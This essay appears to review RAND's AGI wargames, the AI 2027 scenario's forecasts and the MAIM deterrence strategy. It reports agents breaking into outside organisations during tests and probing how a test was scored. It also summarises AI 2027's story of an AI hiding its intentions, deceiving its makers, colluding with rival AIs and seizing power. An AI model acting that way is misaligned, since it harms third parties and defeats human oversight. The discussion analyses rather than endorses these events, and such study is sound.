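In Cyber Surprise, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse, write and repair software. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, describes how American agencies then begin to lose their long-standing secret access to Chinese networks as software flaws disappear at unprecedented speed. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Others cripple systems in Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing but does not rule out a third party or an AI beyond its operators' control.

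RAND held six sessions in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. Many players were willing to escalate. They argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or for using the remaining access before it disappeared, and several said the United States had to "use it or lose it". Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Yet the players had little reliable information about what LING MAO could do or how close American models were to matching it.

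LING MAO's first visible effect is defensive, since China is repairing its own software. Cyber Surprise suggests that these repairs could still cause a crisis if the rival has been relying on the flaws. The million programmers in the first section's example might therefore cause a crisis by repairing networks as well as by breaking into them. The Office of Technology Assessment had found a similar risk in missile shields, because a country that becomes harder to attack may give its rival a reason to attack sooner.

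This story does not need AGI, because a machine that was excellent at software and mediocre at everything else would put the players in the same position. The players feel pressure to act because the designers wrote a closing window of opportunity into the story. Such windows are realistic, since an attacker loses access to an enemy's network when the enemy fixes the flaw that allowed it. But the sessions cannot show how often real governments would face one.

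### Societal Warfare

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on Societal Warfare covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and their worries about its safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

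Players struggled to tell protest from a foreign influence campaign in time to respond. They thought state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved. They also doubted that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough.

These are observations about how a government works, and former officials are well placed to make them. RAND also reports that, according to the players, hostile stories succeeded because their audiences already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the stories were convincing. That may well be true, but it is a hypothesis about American voters. No sample of the public took part in the games, and the designers decided that the campaign would find grievances to exploit. A survey or an experiment would test the hypothesis much better.

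### Tsunami and Breakwater

Day After exercises start after the AGI breakthrough, with groups advising one government about a crisis that has already begun. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a broader game that includes the arrival of AGI. It explores how relations between states might change as they develop AGI and bring it into their societies. National leaders have to manage economic, military and cultural difficulties along the way.

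Tsunami's wider subject makes its lessons harder to trust. If a Day After group discovers that it has no list of dangerous robots, someone can check whether the government has one. Tsunami's designers hoped to learn about the "potential behavior of nations". That requires players who act like the leaders they represent, including foreign ones, when nobody knows what AGI will be able to do.

A newer game, Breakwater, is about when the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to slow it down, and how beliefs about AI timelines affect that decision. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers only "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays.

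### What the games are evidence of

A game cannot show how likely its scenario is, because the designers chose the scenario before anyone played. Even if every group had handled Robot Insurgency badly, that would not make a robot insurgency more likely. Games can still help with the link between the "if" and the "then" described in the first section.

The exercises are best at finding gaps and raising questions that others can answer with better evidence. One run is enough to find that nobody in the room knows who has the authority to shut down a city's self-driving cars, even if four runs are too few to prove anything. Lawyers can then look up the answer. If the authority exists, officials need to learn about it, and if it doesn't, Congress can consider creating it.

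Small samples are a much bigger problem for claims about behaviour. If only 47% of similar groups would make a particular choice, all four groups would still make it about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). So even a unanimous result is consistent with a choice that most groups would not make. The 50 players do not count as 50 separate results, because people in the same room persuade each other.

Repeating an exercise more times gives stronger evidence. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report ten exercises with 119 participants on a virus designed with AI. If all ten groups had agreed on something, the same calculation would give 74% instead of 47%. RAND has also pooled results across scenarios. Its *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control combines 26 games, and the one on economic and social effects also combines 26. Both sets include a scenario called Business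 and Civil Society, so they may share some games, and the total may be less than 52.

Summaries can also make agreement look broader than it was. In their key takeaways, Smith and colleagues write that "many participants" in Robot Insurgency saw a need for secure communications and backup systems. According to the detailed findings, all four groups discussed backups, but only one made the good point that a rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications.

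Whether players act like real leaders is harder to settle. They know that nobody will die, and they do not have to live with the consequences. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly examined records of Cold War games played by American officials and found that the officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Games therefore do not always lead players to escalate. The players in Cyber Surprise might have done so because of the lower stakes of a cyberattack, the closing window or the particular people RAND invited.

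The designers influence the results as well as the choice of subject. To some extent, players will always ask for whatever the designers have left out. In Robot Insurgency, the players asked for better attribution after the designers withheld the culprit's identity, and for research into the psychology of rogue agents after the designers made those agents silent.

Defenders of games can reply that real attackers also hide, and that players know things the designers don't. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Other people can think of some of those things, which is a good reason to invite players from outside the design team. Inviting outsiders helps less when most of them are analysts who already study AI policy.

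Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" loss of control. They write that nobody knows how the risk might appear, but that people often describe its potential size as very large. Their argument uses the reasoning behind the break-even rule but leaves out the probability. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long worried about disasters caused by AI. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. Even so, the number of games about rogue AI is not evidence of how likely rogue AI is.

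The exercises test only whether a group can agree to order a shutdown, because no real machine is there to obey or disobey the order. Girven, a RAND researcher, overstates what they test in writing that they are "testing whether society can maintain control" of AI.

RAND could get closer to a real test by changing one part of a scenario at a time. Smith and colleagues plan something like this for future runs, in which some groups may be able to attribute the attack quickly or may have better-protected infrastructure. Suppose RAND ran four games, gave a quick attribution tool to two groups chosen at random, and only those two chose to work with China. If the tool made no difference, that result would still have a one-in-six chance, because there are six ways to pick two groups out of four. With eight games and the tool given to four groups, the chance of a perfect split would be only 1 in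 70. The designers would also have to keep the rest of the scenario fixed between runs, whereas in 2025 they adjusted it to sharpen the discussion.

### Strategies for several futures

The rubric leaves out the future in which AGI never arrives, but other RAND research offers a way to include it. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out an approach that became known as robust decision-making. Analysts use a computer to test each strategy in many possible futures, often thousands, instead of predicting one future and choosing the best strategy for it. They look for the conditions in which a promising strategy fails, then try to improve the strategy. A robust strategy does tolerably well in most of these futures, though it may not be the best in any.

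This simplified example compares three strategies across three futures, using invented losses. Higher numbers are worse. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how much more a strategy loses than the best of the three in that future.

| Strategy | AGI never arrives | AGI comes gradually to several countries | AGI comes suddenly to one country | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 30 (30) | 35 (20) | 50 (0) | 30 |
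| Resilience | 8 (8) | 15 (0) | 60 (10) | 10 |
| Wait and see | 0 (0) | 30 (15) | 100 (50) | 50 |

Resilience means measures such as better-protected networks, backup systems and ways to talk to rivals in a crisis. It is the best choice in only one of the three futures, but it comes close to the best in the other two. A crash programme wastes a lot if AGI never comes, and waiting is disastrous if it comes suddenly. With these numbers, the crash programme has a lower average loss than resilience only if someone puts the chance of a sudden arrival above about two-thirds.

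The result depends on how much resilience would help in the worst future. If the loss under resilience there were 90 instead of 60, its largest regret would be 40, and the crash programme would be the more robust choice. So people who disagree about the strategy should examine that loss estimate. A Day After exercise might help them, for example by showing whether a group with backup communications coped better.

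Planning only for the worst future would instead favour the crash programme, because its largest loss in the table is 50, compared with 60 for resilience and 100 for waiting. In 2025, Predd and Matan Chorev, who now directs the RAND division that Mitre led that year, published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* titled "America Should Assume the Worst About AI".

Mitre and Predd's title is ambiguous as a rule for choosing between programmes, because their own list includes more than one possible "worst". Suppose the table had a fourth future, in which a hasty programme loses control of its own machine, with losses of 100 for the crash programme and 70 for resilience. The same rule would now favour resilience. Two people who assume the worst could therefore demand opposite policies if one fears a Chinese wonder weapon and the other fears a rogue machine.

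The advice is much better as a rule for contingency planning. A government that writes a plan for a rogue AI spends little and commits itself to nothing until the crisis comes, so it can prepare for several incompatible disasters at once. Predd gave a more careful version in an interview on the podcast The Trajectory, saying that leaders should treat AGI as credible but deeply uncertain, and assume that it will be transformational if it arrives. This is pessimistic about the consequences but leaves open how likely AGI is. Chorev has also warned, in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, against the tendency to argue that everything we know about the world disappears overnight.

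David Frelinger and Karl Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is close to the middle row of the table. It borrows from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow down a race. In the podcast interview RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller said that most of the argument applies to future advanced AI whether or not it takes the form of a single AGI.

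That makes their strategy less dependent on AGI, though still partly dependent on AI progress. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, backup power and secure communications would keep most of their value, but ways of countering much more advanced weapons would lose some of theirs. A government can therefore start with the measures that would be useful anyway and spend more on the others as evidence of AI progress accumulates.

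### The games and the incidents of July 2026

Robot Insurgency was set in late 2025 or early 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. The exercise's designers were right to take seriously the idea that agents might attack real networks without being ordered to, and the date they chose was close.

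The differences are just as important. The real agents did not kill anyone or take over factories, and they were not AGI by most definitions. They were also much easier to investigate than the silent agents in the game, because METR could study the Hugging Face agents' messages and reasoning. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. One partial match also does not validate the method, since RAND has written many scenarios and some were bound to resemble later events.

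Attribution was difficult at first, as the designers had assumed. Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. But OpenAI worked this out within days, and it had records that no government agency could have collected from outside. Anthropic's case took longer, with the company disclosing the break-ins about three months after the earliest ones.

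In Robot Insurgency, many players noted that most AI expertise is in private companies and that the government might need to partner with them. Later exercises in Europe put more emphasis on this dependence. In those exercises, governments had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). The incidents of July resemble that situation more than a mystery about Chinese hackers. In a new version of Robot Insurgency, one player could be the head of the company whose agents carried out the attack. She would have the logs, and her lawyers would be advising her not to release them.

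## AI 2027, a scenario with dates

RAND's designers set their crises 12 to 18 months ahead, without claiming that such crises would happen then. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, dates its events and goes month by month through 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, so it is fair to check their dates.

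### From automated coding to superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026, its AI lets it improve its algorithms 50% faster, so it does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half.

In March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that codes better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Progress on algorithms is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because other parts of research slow it down and each extra coder adds less than the last. OpenBrain then trains the system on its weaker skills, such as deciding which experiments to run. By September the system's successor makes a year's progress on algorithms every week.

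| Milestone | Date in the story |
|---|---|
| AI does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| AI does the same for every mental task in AI research | August 2027 |
| AI is vastly better at AI research than the best human | November 2027 |
| AI is much better than the best human at every mental task (superintelligence) | December 2027 |

### China, Taiwan and the two endings

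In February 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, which are the numbers needed to run it. The American president retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on China's leading AI company. They do little damage because China has already disconnected its main data centre from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

By August, American officials are asking whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattacks. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres. China has 10% of the world's computing power for AI, while American companies have 70%. Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. China also proposes an arms control treaty, but the United States is not interested.

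In October a newspaper reports evidence that OpenBrain's newest AI is working against the company. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits in two.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The AI designs a superintelligent successor that is loyal to it instead of to OpenBrain. The successor convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. After a huge arms build-up, the two governments agree in 2029 to replace both AIs with a shared one. The agreement is a sham that the AIs arranged between themselves, and in 2030 the shared AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

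In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. Researchers catch the AI lying, shut it down and build a replacement whose reasoning they can read in English. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, so the president gives it most of the computing power of its American rivals. China considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. By February 2028, American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese research by 40%. Lindsay describes the eventual result as a beneficent AGI.

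Two votes on a committee of ten therefore decide between extinction and a good future. Nobody could forecast such a vote, and AI 2027 does not claim to. The race ending was written first, as the most plausible continuation, and the other was added to show a more hopeful one.

### What the authors claimed about the dates

AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess, but also as one of many possible futures. At publication, 2027 was the authors' modal year for AGI, meaning the single most likely one. AGI can still be more likely to arrive after the modal year than by the end of it. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 25%. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls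 in 2029.

The authors' median forecasts were also later than the story's dates. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, three years after OpenBrain builds one. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Alexander's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario saying they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive.

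AI 2027 also says that the progress it describes in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, so it might take as long as five years or as little as about ten weeks.

### How they built the forecasts

For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For the superhuman coder, it uses METR's data on the longest coding tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. That length doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2024, and every 4 months after that. The forecast then allows for the gap between METR's tasks and real work.

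The result depends heavily on whether the doublings get faster. Suppose an AI can handle 15-minute tasks in March 2025. If the length of task it can handle doubles every 4 months, it reaches 16 hours by March 2027. But the scenario requires an AI to handle tasks that would take a human years. Even one working year, about 2,000 hours, is 13 doublings from 15 minutes, which would take until the middle of 2029.

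If each doubling instead takes 15% less time than the one before, the same 13 doublings take only 23 months, which fits the story. After 27 months, the formula gives tasks of infinite length. That could make sense, since an AI that can manage a ten-year project may be able to manage one of any length. But the two curves are hard to tell apart from the early data. The first three doublings take 12 months on the first curve and just over 10 on the second, yet the superhuman coder arrives more than two years later on the first. Lindsay's complaint that such forecasts create an "illusion of precision" has some force here.

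The AI 2027 team has conceded problems with this model several times. In July 2025, its changes moved the model's median back by a year and a half. In December, it replaced a graph in the scenario because it had generated the curve incorrectly, and at the end of that month its organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a new model that still relied on METR's trend. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". People disagree strongly about whether the growth will speed up, and nobody knows what length of task would amount to automated coding.

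They have since added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they prefer, on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from uplift, because a factor of 1 means no help, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, and the remainder doubles every six months, they will work 9 times as fast in two years (1 + 0.5 × 2⁴ = 9).

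In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam objects more to the data than to the shape of the curve. He cites internal figures from OpenAI and Google that show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario or METR's trend suggests. By his account, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario's curve. This may be the more serious criticism, because OpenBrain can only automate its research if its AI can do the messy parts of that research. The uplift method partly addresses this criticism by starting from real work, but good measurements of uplift are scarce.

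For the steps after the superhuman coder, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would need on their own, then how much AI would speed them up. If humans would need four years and AI makes the work ten times faster, the step takes about five months, roughly the gap between the first two milestones. If AI makes it only three times faster, the step takes 16 months. There was no measured trend to extend for these steps, since no company has ever had such a coder.

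### The conjunction rule

However good the forecasts are, a long story built on them is unlikely to come true in full. The reason is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every future in which both A and B happen is one in which A happens, so the two together cannot be more probable than A alone. A detailed story therefore cannot be more probable than any of its parts. Here is a simplified version of the race ending, with invented probabilities:

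| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI codes better than any human by the end of 2027 | 30% | 30% |
| Superintelligence follows within a year | 50% | 15% |
| China steals a leading American model along the way | 60% | 9% |
| The superintelligence secretly works against its makers | 40% | 3.6% |
| It persuades both governments to give it control | 70% | 2.5% |

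Three of the five steps are at least as likely as not, and the whole story still has only a 2.5% chance.

The 2.5% is the probability of this particular story, but the same disaster could happen in other ways. The theft, for example, makes the story more exciting, but the AI could take control without it. If the theft has no effect on the other steps, leaving it out raises the total to 4.2%. Superintelligence might also arrive in 2033 and take control then. Estimating the probability of the disaster requires adding up the probabilities of all the ways it could happen, including those that nobody has written a story about.

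Lifland told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working out even when a particular one is unlikely.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

Readers often get the rule backwards. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations that year.

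The geometric mean of the forecasters' estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. They rated the combination more than three times as likely, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. They made the same mistake with a 30% fall in American oil consumption, giving it 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when it came with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

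Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. An invasion of Poland (the antecedent) would very probably have led to a diplomatic break (the consequent), and the forecasters let that high conditional probability raise their estimate that both would happen.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so the experiment does not show that any of them was inconsistent. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *Burdensome Details*, where he asks what the forecasters could have done to avoid the error when none of them knew about the comparison. The second group may also have been closer to the truth, since the mention of Poland may have reminded them of a danger that the first group had overlooked. A reader of *AI 2027* might have good reason to raise an estimate after learning of a route to war they had not considered, but they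 should then raise their estimate for the war by at least as much as for the story.

Small changes to the question make this error much less common. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher estimate for it. Only 25% did so when the question asked how many men out of 100 instead, and 11% when students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

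Readers of a scenario can do the same by imagining 100 futures and counting how many include each event. Based on the table above, AI codes better than any human by the end of 2027 in 30 of them, superintelligence follows in 15, and the full scenario happens in two or three.

### What the detail is good for

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could help planners by stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but that relying on scenarios to estimate probabilities could be highly misleading.

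Kokotajlo and his colleagues defend detail on similar grounds. They based the story partly on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say that being concrete made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. If they had written only that a superintelligence would find some way to win, readers could not have said which step was wrong.

For example, in the story, OpenBrain's researchers switch in 2027 from AI that reasons in English to AI that reasons in long strings of numbers, which humans cannot easily read. That makes it much easier for the AI to hide its intentions. AI 2027 says the story would be importantly different and more optimistic if AI were still reasoning mostly honestly in English when it automates research. A government can learn from this that the design choice is worth watching, which it could not have learned from a vaguer warning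 about deceptive machines.

Detail also makes it easier for critics to commit to predictions of their own. *My AI Predictions for 2027* argues that the scenario is far off, and predicts, among other things, that AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way at the end of that year. By January 2028 it should be fairly clear which predictions were closer. Arguments about whether superintelligence is "near" can rarely be checked this way.

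Kokotajlo had already written a shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It got many things wrong but correctly predicted broad controls on exports of AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. That record is some evidence of skill, although one person's successes could also be partly luck.

### Grading the first year

In February 2026, the authors graded their own predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress on the numerical measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

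| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They graded their own predictions, and some of the scores depend on choices they made. Averaging across all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but 7 of them were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead and reported the lower figure.

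The result for METR's trend is harder to accept at face value. AI progressed at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the AI 2027 model that reached the superhuman coder on the scenario's date, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph published by mistake. The second figure is the fairer grade for the scenario because readers saw that graph.

Uplift was also behind, mainly because AI 2027 had overestimated it for early 2025. After the scenario was published, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The authors then lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year.

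The grade implies a later takeoff. AI 2027 puts the takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, between January and December 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that becomes 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Their timelines have shortened since then. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast changed partly because of METR's newer measurements. Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task he thought such a coder must handle from three years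 to one, because the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the length of task AI can handle doubling every four months, that judgement alone makes the forecast about six months earlier.

Revenue was even further above the scenario's projection by the time one of the authors discussed the grading on the blog Second Thoughts. Their August update slightly shortened the timelines again.

The newest reaction is *Quickly, There's No Time* by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). He disagrees with the latest AI 2027 update and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

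### Where the grading stops

The grading has limits even as a test of the antecedent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people, such as Lifland and the company Mechanize, can agree about future test scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because some think the tests are a poor guide to it. The grading also cannot show whether an AI's goals match its makers' goals, though both endings depend on this. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* commented that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned until something goes wrong.

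The numerical results discussed for AI 2027 provide even less evidence about war, because they concern computing power, money, test scores and help for programmers. Two strategists could expect AI to improve equally fast, yet one might believe that superintelligence could find and destroy an enemy's submarines, while the other agrees with James Fearon that countermeasures would thwart it. Both would have given the same odds on OpenAI's revenue reaching $20 billion, so neither has reason to change their mind now that it has.

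The result most relevant to strategy is that the leading American company is only slightly ahead of its American rivals. If several of these companies reach the same ability within two months of each other, a committee that oversees only one of them cannot decide whether the world slows AI development.

Readers can also check some of the scenario's political predictions for 2026. It has Beijing start to merge its AI companies into a national project in the middle of that year. Rendall and colleagues doubted in 2026 that China was racing to superintelligence at all. If they are right, the military part of the scenario could turn out wrong even if the technology arrives on time.

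AI 2027 places the confrontation over Taiwan and the plans to attack data centres in 2027, so nobody can check these forecasts yet. It describes its forecasts up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the later ones, and compares predicting the strategy of a superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

Even if everything in the race ending comes true, it won't settle whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, a question officials ask in August 2027. Both countries build new missile interceptors and new missiles that are harder to intercept, but the story never shows which would win, because the AIs make their deal first.

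"AI 2027" does not recommend policies. Its authors say they would not endorse many of the choices in either ending, though they do think the committee should vote to slow down. Larsen later helped write a report that does make recommendations. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for an international deal, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. If superintelligence would take a decade anyway, the agreed pace would delay hardly anyone. The burdens would then come mainly from inspections and any limits that also affected ordinary AI.

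Mowshowitz suggests a good test for such plans. A plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027. The proposed deal does well on the second part but could easily fail the first, because Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate it and agree on how to verify it before the race was over.

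## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a strategy built on a conditional

In *AI 2027*, the White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, a month before that scenario, proposed a strategy of deterrence based on the same kind of attack. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, and that a state that expected this would hold back.

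They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes sabotage that could range from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that AI training needs.

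### The argument, step by step

IAPS, a think tank, reduces the argument to three claims and two conclusions. A longer version makes it easier to see which parts anyone can check today.

| Step | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence would have a monopoly on power, even over states with nuclear weapons. | A future machine |
| 2. Rival governments believe this and would not trust the owner's promises. | States today |
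| 3. They would notice the project before it succeeded. | Both |
| 4. They could disable it. | Both |
| 5. They would do so despite the risk of war. | States today |
| 6. The state running the project expects them to. | States today |
| 7. So states are deterred from trying. | The conclusion |

Rival governments would have the same reason to attack if they wrongly believed that superintelligence would provide the monopoly. They might also attack for fear that nobody would control the machine. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) warn of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. They argue that even a country's allies would be gravely concerned if it started one.

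Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected to the last step, arguing that a country that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state that owns it, and the programme costs 10 whether or not it succeeds. If sabotage stops the programme with probability s and does no other harm, trying brings 100 × (1 − s) − 10 on average, which is positive until s passes 90%. If the sabotage also did damage of 50 to the rest of the country, the break-even point would fall to 60%. A threat to do more damage therefore deters better, but carrying it out is more likely to start a war.

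Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. That is reasonable, but delay and better information fall short of the "assured malfunction" in the strategy's name. They also say that MAIM works by preemption, unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

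### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the owner of a superintelligence would have to destroy the rival's weapons before it could fire them, or intercept nearly all of them in flight. James Fearon argues that neither is likely, and he means his argument to cover superintelligence as well as AGI. His essay appears in a 2025 collection on the AGI race by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

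An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons, and destroy them almost simultaneously. Suppose there are 100 such targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, it destroys all 100 only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Even if the chance for each target is 99.9%, at least one survives about one time in ten, and a single submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

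In practice the chances would probably not be independent. A method that found one submarine might find them all, but a hidden flaw in it could let them all escape. Nobody could run a full test beforehand, just as nobody could have rehearsed a nuclear attack on Reagan's shield. Fearon sees this as the central difficulty, because an attacker needs to know that the odds are good, and he does not see how even a superintelligence could estimate them reliably.

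The defender can also make the problem harder by adding decoys or by choosing its moves at random, for example with a private coin toss that no machine can predict. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy forces hunting them could not follow. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be computationally intractable, however good the computer.

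Fearon thinks missile defence faces even greater obstacles. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys remain a problem, as they were for Reagan's shield. A country that doubted its missiles would get through could deliver bombs some other way. Russia, which worried about American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon suggests that smugglers, who bring huge quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, could bring in small nuclear devices too.

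His answers are weaker against attacks on people and computers. A country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, but he concedes that he does not know what it could do if a machine learned to brainwash or blackmail the people who run those systems. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world. The effects of a cyberattack on command systems would probably be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered.

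Hendrycks and Khoja take the contrary view, which depends more on speed than on any particular weapon. They argue that the main advantage of owning a superintelligence would be the ability to develop and field new breakthroughs faster than anyone else. Even if every countermeasure on Fearon's list would work, a navy needs years to build submarines and change its habits, and Fearon accepts that politics and organisation would affect how quickly a country responded. But he points out that the attacker also has to turn ideas into hardware, and that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production methods and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. The danger that the owner gains a brief advantage before rivals adapt is therefore greatest for cyber weapons, which need the least new hardware.

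The owner would also need a large lead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that any state could get one, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that once AI does the research itself, a gap of months could become enormous. That depends on how much faster the research would go, which is also the least tested part of *AI 2027*.

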